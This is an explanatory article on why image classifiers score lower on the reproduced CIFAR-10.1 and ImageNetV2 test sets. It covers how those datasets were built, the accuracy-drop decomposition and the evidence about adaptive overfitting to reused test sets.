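# Why models lose accuracy on faithful reproductions of benchmark test sets

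## Test sets, sampling and the idea of a reproduced benchmark

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "truck". Developers give a learning algorithm a training set, a large collection of photographs that each have a class name (the label) attached, and the algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. Agreement on the training set proves little, because a program with enough internal numbers can memorise the photographs. Developers therefore hold back a second collection of labelled photographs, the test set, and measure the classifier's accuracy, which is the share of these it gets right.

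A benchmark is a training set and a test set that many researchers share so that they can compare their models. CIFAR-10, with ten classes of very small images, and ImageNet, with a thousand classes of ordinary photographs, have been among the most heavily used benchmarks in machine learning. Both come with a collection protocol, a written account of how their makers gathered, labelled and filtered the images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) followed the CIFAR-10 protocol again to build a reproduced test set. A year later, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) reported the same exercise for both benchmarks. Every model they tried lost accuracy on the new images, by roughly 3 to 15 percentage points. Researchers still disagree about the reason, and their disagreement is hard to follow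 without elementary sampling theory and some knowledge of how people made the two datasets.

### What a test score estimates

A test score is useful mainly as a prediction of how a classifier will do on new images. A classifier that gets 90% of the test images right should get about 90% right on further images of the same kind. Statisticians make "of the same kind" precise by imagining a distribution, a source from which one can repeatedly draw labelled images at random. Researchers want to know the probability that the classifier is right on the next draw. They can't compute it because they don't have the whole distribution, so they estimate it from a sample, much as a pollster estimates a country's opinion from a few thousand voters. According to Recht and colleagues, essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning relies on this step from sample to distribution.

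A test score, like a poll, has sampling error. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the score. Chance variation is greatest when the true accuracy is 50%. The standard error is then the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000, or half a percentage point, and the interval extends about two standard errors to each side. The interval is narrower for models with accuracy above 50%. Even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most about two points either way. Sampling error alone therefore cannot explain why a model scores 80% on one set of 10,000 images and 70% on another.

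The estimate is good only if, first, the test images come from the source that the forecast is about and, second, the classifier does not depend on those images. A researcher can break the second condition without ever training on a test image. Suppose she trains a hundred versions of a classifier, scores them all on the test set and keeps the best. That version is probably good, but its score also reflects some luck with those particular images, and that luck will not carry over to new images. This inflation of the score is called adaptive overfitting. Researchers had reason to fear it because whole communities had tuned and selected their models on the same few test sets for years.

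### How CIFAR-10 came about

CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up portion of Tiny Images, a much larger and messier collection. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, describes how groups at MIT and New York University built that collection over six months. They searched several engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista, for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a lexical database that arranges words by meaning. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each noun, removed exact duplicates and images that were mostly white, and shrank the rest to 32 × 32 pixels. This produced 80 million thumbnails from some 79,000 search terms. Each thumbnail's search term served as a rough label, but image search at the time was poor, and Krizhevsky calls these labels extremely unreliable.

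To get reliable labels for CIFAR-10, Alex Krizhevsky and his collaborators paid students to check the images. Each student received one of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), looked through all the thumbnails filed under that word or narrower terms, such as "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate" for ships, and rejected those that did not belong. Students had to ask themselves whether they would be quite likely to give the class name if someone asked them for a single basic category for the main object. They were to reject cartoons, line drawings and any picture with two objects of about equal prominence, even if both belonged to the right class. Odd viewpoints, partly hidden objects and cluttered backgrounds were acceptable. When in doubt, students were to leave an image out, because their instructions treated a wrong inclusion as worse than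 a wrong exclusion.

The labelers were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to hurry. The researchers then checked every label themselves and removed near-copies by comparing images pixel by pixel. They randomly chose 5,000 of the remaining 6,000 images in each class for training and kept the other 1,000 for testing, which gave 10,000 test images in all. This random split guarantees that CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same source, whatever that source is.

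Much of this procedure depended on judgement. The student decided what counted as the main object, or as "quite likely", and the researchers confirmed those decisions. But the raw material was unusually well defined, since anyone with a copy of Tiny Images could return to the same images under the same search terms. According to UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10*, Tiny Images has since gone out of circulation over sensitive content, which reduces that advantage.

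### How ImageNet came about

The name ImageNet refers to both a database and a benchmark, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns against confusing them. The database has more than 14 million images sorted under almost 22,000 WordNet concepts. The same project derived the benchmark from it for a yearly competition, and people who say a model was "trained on ImageNet" usually mean the benchmark's 2012 version. That version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Many of the classes are narrow; 120 are dog breeds.

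*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that ImageNet's makers sent each class's WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. Search engines return only a limited number of results, so the makers also added a word from the parent concept to a query when WordNet's definition contained that word, as in "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch, Italian and other languages.

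Millions of candidates were too many for a group of students to sort, so the makers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for small payments. Each worker saw the definition of one class, a link to its Wikipedia page and a grid of candidate images, and marked the images that contained an object of that class. The instructions encouraged workers to accept images regardless of hidden parts, clutter or the number of objects in the scene, whereas the CIFAR-10 students had instructions to reject many such images.

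Several workers judged each image, and the makers kept it only if a convincing majority marked it as an example of the class. The size of that majority depended on the class, since identifying a Burmese cat takes more votes than identifying a cat. For each class, the makers collected at least ten votes on each image in an initial batch, estimated how reliable each pattern of votes was, and then gathered votes on each remaining image until confidence passed a set threshold. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the benchmark's images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%.

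That figure is impressive, but it doesn't show that each label was the best one for its image. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query had fixed the label before any worker saw the image. Workers only confirmed or rejected that label, and nobody asked whether another class on the list would fit as well or better. A photograph of a keyboard in front of a monitor passes this check under either label. A classifier has a harder task, because it must choose among all thousand classes and the benchmark counts only one as correct. Partly for this reason, researchers report both top-1 accuracy, where the model's first choice must match the label, and top-5 accuracy, where any of its first five choices may match.

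In practice, ImageNet's original test set is its 50,000 validation images, and these are the images Recht and colleagues set out to match. The competition's organisers never released the labels of the 100,000 official test images, and teams could submit only a limited number of attempts to a scoring server. The validation images came with labels and could be used without limit, so researchers developed their models on them and most papers report accuracy on them. Unlike CIFAR-10's training and test images, ImageNet's training and validation images were not a random split of a single collection. The training images came from several sources, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and the photo-sharing site Flickr, while the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr. Recht and colleagues cite a personal communication from Alex Berg, one of the benchmark's makers, for the source of the validation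 images; the published description mentions only several search engines.

### Selection frequency

Much of the later argument depends on selection frequency, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who, shown an image and a class name, mark the image as belonging to the class. If ten workers see a photograph under the heading "whippet" and seven mark it, the photograph's selection frequency is 0.7.

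Recht and colleagues measured selection frequency, the share of workers who select an image as belonging to a class, with tasks modelled closely on the original ones. Each task showed a grid of 48 images with a definition of the class and a Wikipedia link, and at least ten workers saw every image. Images of the African elephant, a familiar and distinctive animal, tended to score between 0.8 and 1.0. Images of the class "nail", meaning the metal fastener, scored much lower because many workers took the word to mean fingernails. A low value can therefore come from a poor or unusual picture, an ambiguous class name, or workers who know too little or read too fast. The value depends on the instructions and the population of workers as well as on the image and the class. Ten votes also give only a rough estimate of the share that a thousand workers would produce.

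### Why repeating the protocol is a test

The cleanest way to check whether test scores can be trusted would have been for a benchmark's makers, around 2009, to collect twice as many test images as they needed, split them at random and lock one half away for ten years. Both halves would have come from the same source, so if a score fell by more than sampling error on the locked half, only tuning could have inflated the original score. Recht and colleagues know of no such reserve for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so the substitute is to repeat the original protocol. This assumes that anyone who gathers, labels and filters images as the protocol describes will get the same kind of images. If the description covered everything that matters to a classifier, and tuning had not inflated the old scores, old and new scores would agree up to sampling error. When they don't, either tuning inflated the old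 score or the two collections differ in some way that the written protocol did not control.

### Three parts of an accuracy drop

Recht and colleagues turn this reasoning into a piece of bookkeeping. Call the original test set S and the source behind it D; call the reproduced test set S′ and its source D′. They write their formula with a loss L, the share of images a model gets wrong, so that a model which does worse on the new images has a negative difference. It is easier to think in accuracies, which reverses every sign and makes a loss of accuracy come out positive:

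acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

The left side is the accuracy drop, and the brackets on the right are, in order, the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the generalization gap. The equation holds for any numbers because the intermediate terms cancel, so it doesn't explain the drop by itself. It is useful for sorting explanations of the drop by which gap they involve.

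The adaptivity gap is the original score minus the model's true accuracy on the original source. Tuning models using the test set pushes this gap upwards. If nobody had looked at the test set while choosing models, the gap would be only sampling error, as likely to be negative as positive.

The distribution gap is the difference between the model's true accuracy on the two sources. It would remain even if both test sets were infinitely large, because it does not arise from chance. If the new procedure systematically favours harder images, the gap includes that effect, however carefully the builders worked. Each source consists of images together with their labels, so the gap also includes the effect of any change in how labels were matched to images.

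The generalization gap is the sampling error of the reproduced test set. The existing models could not have adapted to the new images, which were collected later, and the builders ran no classifiers on those images while gathering them. For ImageNet, where the new set has 10,000 images, the gap is therefore at most about one percentage point in either direction, at 95% confidence.

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original test set and 70% on a reproduced one of 10,000 images. Sampling error in the new set accounts for perhaps one of the ten points. If the model's true accuracy on the original source is 71%, adaptivity explains nearly all the rest, and the published score was too high. If it is 80%, the published score was accurate, and the new images come from a source on which the model does worse. Both explanations fit the two scores equally well, because no one can observe acc(D) or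 acc(D′). Results from a single model can't distinguish them, so Recht and colleagues ran dozens of models, old and new, and looked for a pattern across them.

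## How CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 were built and what models scored on them

Recht and colleagues ran 30 models on CIFAR-10.1, their June 2018 reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set. Their 2019 paper added newer models and ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 tiny training images, so narrow training could explain why its classifiers do poorly on new images. ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images, each with roughly 100 times as many pixels. If narrow training were the cause, ImageNet models should have lost less accuracy on new images.

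### Building CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10's creators left usable images under every Tiny Images search term (keyword) they drew on, so a second test set could use the same keywords. To identify those keywords, Recht and colleagues looked up every CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images. Each one had a pixel-identical copy there, listed with its keyword.

The keywords mattered because images within a class are spread unevenly across them. The most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and "stealth fighter" comes third. A simple search for airplane pictures would probably have returned mostly airliners, which would have made the test different. The mix of keywords matters for trucks too, though less, since most fire trucks are red and most dump trucks are not. Recht and colleagues therefore took the 25 most common keywords in each class, 250 in all, which account for more than 95% of CIFAR-10,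 and matched the share of each. "Tabby cat", for example, supplies 1.78% of both the original and new test sets. They left out the rarer keywords because learning kinds of picture that hardly occur in the training set does little to improve a classifier's training performance, and including many such pictures might have made the new set harder by accident.

Two of the authors then took on the roles that students and researchers had played in building CIFAR-10. For each keyword, a program showed the first author, acting as the student, the images already in CIFAR-10. This author then picked suitable new ones from the remaining images, following the original instruction sheet, and collected about 9,000 candidates. The second author, acting as the researcher, reviewed them all and removed any that seemed unclear or broke the instructions. If a keyword then had too few images, the first author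 selected more. The first author had to examine every available image for only one keyword, "alley cat", which makes up less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10.

The researchers drew a random sample from the remaining candidates, matching the keyword proportions of CIFAR-10. They then removed near-copies, both within the new set and between it and all of CIFAR-10, and inspected the ten closest matches of every new image by eye. They replaced each removed image with another from the same keyword and repeated the process until they found no more near-copies. Near-copies of CIFAR-10 images were the greater concern, because a classifier may have memorized images it trained on.

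CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, a fifth as many as the original test set. A larger set would have given narrower confidence intervals, but the researchers would have had to use more of the remaining candidate images, which might have been of doubtful quality. With 2,000 images and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.6% to 91.3%. The researchers judged this precise enough because they were not interested in differences of one percentage point.

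### Building ImageNetV2

No convenient stockpile existed for ImageNet, so Recht and colleagues went back to Flickr, the source of nearly all the validation images. They searched the year directly after the period ImageNet's makers had searched, from 11 July 2012, the day after the last public release of the 2012 benchmark data, to 11 July 2013. Searching the original years would have ruled out any change in what people photograph and upload. But ImageNet's makers might already have taken most of the good pictures from those years, and the rest could include near-copies of benchmark images that are hard to spot. The new photographs are slightly later than the old ones, but Recht and colleagues believed the difference was too small to matter much.

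The ImageNetV2 researchers searched Flickr separately for each of a class's WordNet synonyms and downloaded up to 100 images per class, estimating that about one in ten would be good enough. They sorted the results by upload date rather than by "relevance" or "interestingness", because those two orderings may depend on models trained on ImageNet and so might have favored pictures that are easy for current classifiers.

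Some classes did not yield enough usable pictures. For these the authors widened the search in a fixed order, and went on to the next step only if they still needed more:

1. add a word from the parent class to the query, if the class definition contains that word;
2. raise the limit to 200 images;
3. extend the period by a second year, to July 2014;
4. run compound words together ("dialphone" for "dial phone");
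5. choose other search words by hand, including translations.

The first step and the translations come from the ImageNet protocol. In the end they had 208,145 candidates.

Sorting by date brought in near-identical images, because people upload many pictures of the same event at once. The class "horizontal bar", a piece of gymnastics equipment, filled up with similar scenes from the 2012 Olympics. To find these, the ImageNetV2 researchers compared each candidate with other candidates and with ImageNet itself, using raw pixel values, a standard index of structural similarity, and the internal features of a trained network. They then checked the closest pairs by hand. As far as they know, ImageNet's makers had compared only raw pixel values.

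At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged every candidate image, using the copied task described earlier. The researchers also hid at least six original validation images in each grid of 48, three from the class being judged and three from a related class. They disguised the web addresses and resized the new images so that the original ones would not stand out. This gave them selection frequencies for at least 20 original images per class, from the same workers who judged the new images and under the same conditions.

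The ImageNetV2 team needed these figures because it could not repeat the original filter. ImageNet's makers never published the agreement threshold for each class, and their description of the algorithm that set the thresholds omits some details. Even the exact thresholds might not have helped much, because the team could not hire the same population of workers in 2018 as ImageNet had used from 2010 to 2012, and other workers might vote differently on the same picture.

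Recht and colleagues replaced the missing thresholds with a matching step. For each class, they sorted the annotated validation images by selection frequency into five equal-width bins from 0 to 1.0 and calculated the share in each bin. They then drew ten new images for that class in the same proportions. For example, if a class had 20 annotated validation images, with ten in the top bin, six in the second-highest and four in the middle one, they would draw five, three and two new images from those bins. When a bin ran out of candidates, they took an image from the next higher bin. This affected 0.8% of the images and, if anything, made the set easier.

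With a thousand classes, the procedure gives 10,000 images, a test set the authors call MatchedFrequency. The images' average selection frequency is 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the annotated validation images. The authors drew two easier variants from the same candidates, but MatchedFrequency is their main test set, and all ImageNetV2 scores in this section come from it.

Finally, the authors reviewed every picture themselves. On a screen that showed the pictures chosen for a class beside a random sample of validation images, they removed choices that were wrong, blurred, heavily edited or unlike the originals. About half of the new "great white shark" pictures, for example, showed museum models and statues, which were rarer in the validation set, so they replaced some of them with pictures of live sharks. The review took 33 rounds of removal and replacement, most of which changed only a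 few images.

### The scores

The 2019 paper gives results for 34 CIFAR-10 models and 67 ImageNet models. Nearly all are convolutional networks, neural networks that apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. The oldest well-known ImageNet model is AlexNet, from 2012, and VGG and ResNet are later, widely used designs. The researchers ran other people's published code and used already trained models wherever they could. For comparison, they also implemented two older approaches, random features for CIFAR-10 and Fisher vectors for ImageNet. Their Fisher vector models fall well short of the best published results for that method, so they are only a rough baseline.

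Every model did worse on the new images. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for the reproduced sets.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | Reproduced test set | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best model) | 98.4 | 95.5 (94.5 to 96.4) | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, 15 layers | 93.0 | 84.9 (83.2 to 86.4) | 8.1 |
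| ImageNet | PNASNet Large (best model) | 82.9 | 72.2 (71.3 to 73.1) | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 (66.1 to 67.9) | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 (43.0 to 45.0) | 12.5 |

A random-features model had the largest drop on CIFAR-10, falling 15.4 points from 83.3% to 67.9%. On ImageNet, the convolutional networks all lost between 10 and 14 points, even though ImageNet's training data is broader than CIFAR-10's. The best ImageNet model lost far more accuracy than the best CIFAR-10 model.

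Recht and colleagues express the ImageNet loss in years of progress. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the original images to 90% on the new ones. The winners of the ImageNet competition had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014 on the original images, so a model from 2018 scored about as well on the new images as a model from 2013 had on the old ones. This comparison makes the loss sound worse than it is, because the 2013 model would presumably have scored lower on the new images too.

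How models compare also depends on whether one counts correct answers or mistakes. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. VGG lost 8.1 points and made a little over twice as many mistakes. Recht and colleagues noted in their first report that the stronger CIFAR-10 models tended to show larger relative increases in errors, even though they lost fewer points. Someone who has to deal with a classifier's mistakes may care more about the relative increase in errors than about the points lost.

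### A straight line and a stable ranking

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new accuracy against its old one, the points fell close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10 the line is

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

and for ImageNet

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with all accuracies in per cent. To see how firmly the data fix these numbers they refitted the lines to 100,000 random resamples. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet. The first report, with fewer models, had put the CIFAR-10 slope at 1.62.

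A slope above 1 means that a lead on the old test set grows on the new one. For example, the line predicts that two CIFAR-10 models scoring 90% and 95% on the original images will score about 79.4% and 87.9% on the new images. The weaker model loses more than 10 points and the better one about 7, so the gap between them grows from 5 points to 8.5.

The order of the models hardly changed. No CIFAR-10 model moved by more than four places out of 34, and no ImageNet model by more than five out of 67. Many of the changes were between models whose accuracies are too close to tell apart. The four best ImageNet models changed order, for example, but all four scored between 72.1% and 72.2% on the new images, well inside one another's confidence intervals. The old test sets were therefore quite good for telling which of two models is better, even though the scores on them were too high as forecasts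 for the new images.

Some models depart from the line. Cutout is a training method that blanks out a square patch of each training image so that the network can't rely on any single detail. In the 2018 report, adding Cutout to one network raised its accuracy by only 0.12 points on the original test images but by about 1.5 points on the new ones, where the line would have predicted a gain of about 0.2. The difference is about 25 of the 2,000 new images, so it is only suggestive. With another network, the gains were about 1 point on the original images and 2.2 points on the new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model in the table, which was also trained on images altered in automatically chosen ways, scored about 2 points above the line.

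A straight line also fails when the accuracies span a wide range. The weakest Fisher vector model scored 21.2% on the original ImageNet images. The ImageNet line for convolutional networks predicts about 3% on the new images, but the model scored 15.0%. Recht and colleagues found a better fit on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is hard to gain. On this scale, old and new ImageNet accuracies lie close to one line for all models, from 21% to 83%.

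The interpretation of the slopes depends on the scale. In percentage points, VGG's drop on CIFAR-10 is almost three times that of the best model. On the probit scale, calculated from the accuracies in the table, VGG loses about 0.44 units and the best model about 0.45. Most of the stronger model's apparent advantage therefore reflects how little room there is near the top of the percentage scale. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.31 units for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best model, a difference not much larger than sampling error. Better models stay better on the new images, but whether they are also more robust depends on which scale is used to measure the drop.

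### Simple explanations that failed

A drop this large could come from an ordinary mistake or accident, so Recht and colleagues checked the possible causes one by one. Most of the checks concern CIFAR-10, where retraining a model takes little compute.

Sampling error is the easiest explanation to dismiss. VGG's 95% interval runs from 92.5% to 93.5% on the original images and from 83.2% to 86.4% on the new ones, a gap of 6 points between the nearest ends. Even for the best CIFAR-10 model, which has the smallest drop, the intervals are more than 1.5 points apart. Sampling error could produce these gaps only if the draw of 2,000 new images were extraordinarily unlucky. The number of models tested adds only limited support to this argument, because they were all tested on the same images and an unlucky draw would have lowered all their scores together.

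Near-duplicates looked like a more promising explanation for the drop in accuracy. While cleaning the new set, the researchers noticed that many images in the original CIFAR-10 test set closely resemble training images. They show the same object in the same pose, but with a different zoom, colour or stretch, or shifted slightly to one side. By the researchers' standard, about 800 images, or 8% of the test set, are near-duplicates. Most classifiers get between 99% and 100% of these right, as expected if they have memorised the training set. The original test set was therefore slightly easier than the new one, which has no near-duplicates.

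One can work out how generous. Suppose a model scores 93% overall and gets every near-duplicate right, and call its accuracy on the other 92% of the images x. Then

0.93 = 0.92 × x + 0.08 × 1.00

so x = 0.85 / 0.92, or about 92.4%. Without the near-duplicates the model's score would fall by 0.6 points, while VGG and ResNet models with that score lost 8 to 9. The correction grows for weaker models but stays small beside their drops. For the random-features model at 83.3%, the same sum gives about 81.8%, and that model scored 67.9% on the new images. On ImageNet the authors found very few near-duplicates within the existing data.

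Re-tuning one model for the new test set recovered little of its lost accuracy. Researchers tried this to check whether developers had chosen training settings, called hyperparameters, that happened to suit the old images better than the new ones. They trained a 16-layer VGG model with seven values for the learning rate (how fast the network learns), five for dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and five for weight decay (which keeps its internal numbers small). Dropout and weight decay both discourage the network from memorising. The best of the 175 combinations raised accuracy on the new set from 85.3% to 85.8%, a gain of ten images out of 2,000. Even that gain may be partly luck, because the researchers picked the winner by its score on the new test set itself. The experiment shows that routine re-tuning of this model would not have recovered the lost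 8 points, but it covers only one architecture and three settings, so other choices made by developers could still matter.

Cross-validation on the existing CIFAR-10 images gave no sign that the original 10,000 test images were unusually easy, and it would not have predicted the drop on the new ones. The researchers divided the 50,000 training images into five parts of 10,000. Each part in turn served as the test set, and three models were retrained from scratch on the other four parts plus the original test images. VGG scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts, against 93.6% on the original test set in this comparison and 84.9% on the new one. A wide ResNet scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the five parts, slightly above its 95.7% on the original test set, and fell to 89.7% on the new images. The third model showed the same pattern.

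For ImageNet they did the same with five samples of 50,000 training images and a 50-layer ResNet. The model's top-5 accuracy was within a tenth of a point of 92.6% on all five samples, 92.5% on the validation set, and 84.7% on the new images. This result is more surprising than the one for CIFAR-10 because ImageNet's training and validation images differ in their sources. The model still scored about the same on both, but almost 8 points lower on new images from the validation set's own source.

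Cross-validation also gives some evidence about whether developers tuned their designs to the particular images in the old test set. If they had, we would expect models to score lower when tested on other parts of the dataset, and they didn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers also watch how well and how quickly a model learns the training images, so they may have adapted their designs to those images too.

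Class imbalance explains almost none of the accuracy drop. Ships account for a disproportionate share of the keywords outside the top 25, so leaving those keywords out meant that only 8% of the new CIFAR-10 images were ships, compared with 10% in the original. A second version has exactly 200 images per class and draws on the 50 most common keywords in each. On this version, VGG's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.0%, the weakest model gained 0.8 points, and the best model's drop from the original test set stayed at 2.9 points.

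The ImageNetV2 team removed and replaced pictures by hand over 33 rounds of review, which could have made the set harder. To check, they ran a ResNet on every saved intermediate version after the set was final. Its accuracy had risen by about 4 points over the course of the review, so the review had made the test easier, as one would expect from removing wrong and blurred pictures. Without it, the drop would have been larger. The full collection of models also fell along a straight line on the first version, so the review did not create that pattern either.

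Many wrong labels or unrecognisable pictures in the new test sets could have lowered the models' scores. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues looked at the images that most models got wrong and found all of them valid and recognisable to a person. Because they had also collected the images, they acknowledged that their judgement might be biased and tested other people on the hardest ones. They also retrained a model with some of the new images and trained networks to tell the old set from the new, but neither experiment explained the drop. By elimination, they came to suspect small differences in how people had selected and labelled the pictures.

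## The view that models had been tuned to the old test sets

Recht and colleagues write that conventional wisdom would attribute a drop like theirs to tuning. By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost ten years, keeping the designs that scored well and building the next models on them. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) had already cited the ImageNet competition as a place where people typically reuse one test set many times, each time with the earlier scores in mind. If this reuse had inflated the published scores by chance, every model would score lower on new images, which is what happened.

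### How much luck a test set allows

Suppose first that researchers fix k classifiers before anyone draws the n test images. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the classical bound for this case:

P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

The exponential bounds the chance that one classifier's score is too high by more than ε. The factor of 2 covers scores that are too low as well, and the factor of k adds up the chances for all the classifiers. Setting the right side to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 10,000 test images, a thousand classifiers all have scores within 2.3 percentage points of their true accuracy, at 95% confidence. For a million classifiers, the margin is only 3.0 points, because k appears only inside the logarithm. Trying many models and keeping the best is therefore fairly harmless, as long as the list of models was fixed in advance.

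In practice, researchers look at the last score before deciding what to try next, so the next classifier depends on the test images and the bound no longer applies to it. Blum and Hardt show how much this can inflate scores with an attack that needs no knowledge of the images. On a test with two classes, the attacker submits k lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, some a little more by luck. She keeps the lists that scored at least 50% and takes their majority vote for each image. These lists agree with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 1,000 lists and 10,000 images, the final list scores about 57%, though it would do no better than chance on new images. The inflation grows with √(k/n), whereas for classifiers fixed in advance it grows only with √(log k / n).

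Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, express the same difference in terms of sample size. An analyst who fixes m questions beforehand needs a number of examples that grows with log m. If she chooses questions based on earlier answers, and those answers are plain averages over the examples, the number can grow in proportion to m. A single round of choosing questions this way is enough to cause the faster growth.

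In their 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who works more like a computer vision researcher than an attacker with random lists does. She has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 measured attributes and a label set by coin flip. She looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction on both sets, then builds a classifier that takes a vote of the 500 strongest. It scores over 63% on both sets, but its true accuracy is 50%. Her method doesn't look like cheating, since careful analysts do check patterns on held-out data, yet her test score is 13 points too high, which is about as much as the ImageNet models lost.

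Tuning could therefore have produced a drop of the observed size. But these results show what can happen in bad cases and give little evidence of what ordinary researchers do, so whether tuning did cause the drop has to be tested empirically.

### Later models should have gained less

Recht and colleagues argue that a network from 2018 builds on many more rounds of tuning than one from 2012, so luck should account for more of its score on the original test set. If a quarter of every point gained on the old images came from tuning, models would gain only three quarters of a point on the new images, and a line plotting new accuracy against old accuracy would have a slope of 0.75. If all recent progress came from tuning, the line would be flat.

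Both measured slopes, 1.69 and 1.11, were above 1. Between AlexNet and the best ImageNet model, for example, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original test set and by 28.2 on the reproduced one. Whatever lowered the scores did not reduce the later models' gains.

The comparison between the two benchmarks is also evidence against this view. The best CIFAR-10 model lost far less accuracy than the best ImageNet model, but it should have lost more if tuning were the cause. CIFAR-10 is small enough for almost anyone to experiment with, so researchers have probably tuned models to it more than to ImageNet. Its test set also has a fifth as many images, which makes it easier for a model to score well by chance.

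The slope is weaker evidence against tuning than it first appears. Harder images can push a slope above 1 on their own, since a weak model has more borderline answers to lose than a model near 100%, and this effect could mask a moderate amount of tuning. The later models' advantage disappears on the probit scale, and a later correction to the matching step brings even the plain ImageNet slope close to 1. These results don't suggest that recent progress was an illusion, which would require a slope far below 1, but the slope can't rule out a point or two of inflation in the newest models' accuracy.

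Recht and colleagues concede that the argument would also miss tuning that raised every model's score by roughly the same amount, since this would shift the whole line without changing its slope. For that to happen, AlexNet must have gained as much from tuning by 2012 as its successors had by 2018, which seems odd but is not absurd. Perhaps everyone inherited a few early choices that happened to suit the old test images. The cross-validation results are weak evidence against that. Recht and colleagues write that testing for such a uniform gain would probably require new test data from exactly the same source as the old.

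### Competitions with a hidden second test set

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, has been producing such data for years. Its organisers shuffle each test set and split it into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit answers for the whole test set without knowing which examples are in which part. They see only their public score until the competition ends, so they can adapt a model to the public part but not to the private part, which determines the winner. When the split is random, there is no distribution gap between the parts, so the public score minus the private score is the adaptivity gap, apart from sampling error.

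In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited blog posts and forum discussions about Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing test data leads to overfitting. There are certainly real cases. In a competition on data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, Lubos Motl's team led the public ranking but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the public leaderboard, adjusting parameters half automatically to raise its score. Its public results had a sharp peak that did not appear in its private results.

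*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined how common such overfitting is by comparing public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In the four largest of these, which drew between 5,859 and 35,247 submissions each, private accuracy was close to public accuracy. With heavy overfitting, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stayed flat.

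Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top 10% of submissions, since these were the most likely to have been tuned to the public test set. In two of the four competitions, public and private scores still closely matched. In a third, about predicting insurance purchases, public scores were about 1 point higher than private ones. In the fourth, on speech recognition, private scores were higher by a similar amount, which is the opposite of the effect expected from tuning.

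They then tested whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce. For each submission, they held the total number of mistakes fixed and calculated how often a new random split of the test set would give a gap at least as large. In three of the four competitions, more gaps were improbably large than chance would explain. The excess was greatest among the top submissions and smallest among each team's first attempt, as expected if models had been tuned to the test sets. This is the best evidence for adaptive overfitting in the study. But with about 200,000 test examples, even a tiny gap counts as improbable, and many submissions resemble one another, so one unlucky split can give thousands of them improbably large gaps at once.

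In most of the 34 competitions, the gap between public and private accuracy, averaged over all submissions, was no more than 2 points, and it was negative as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one of them, the organisers confirmed that the split had not been properly random. Another used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part of between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. The original CIFAR-10 test set has that many, and ImageNet's has five times as many.

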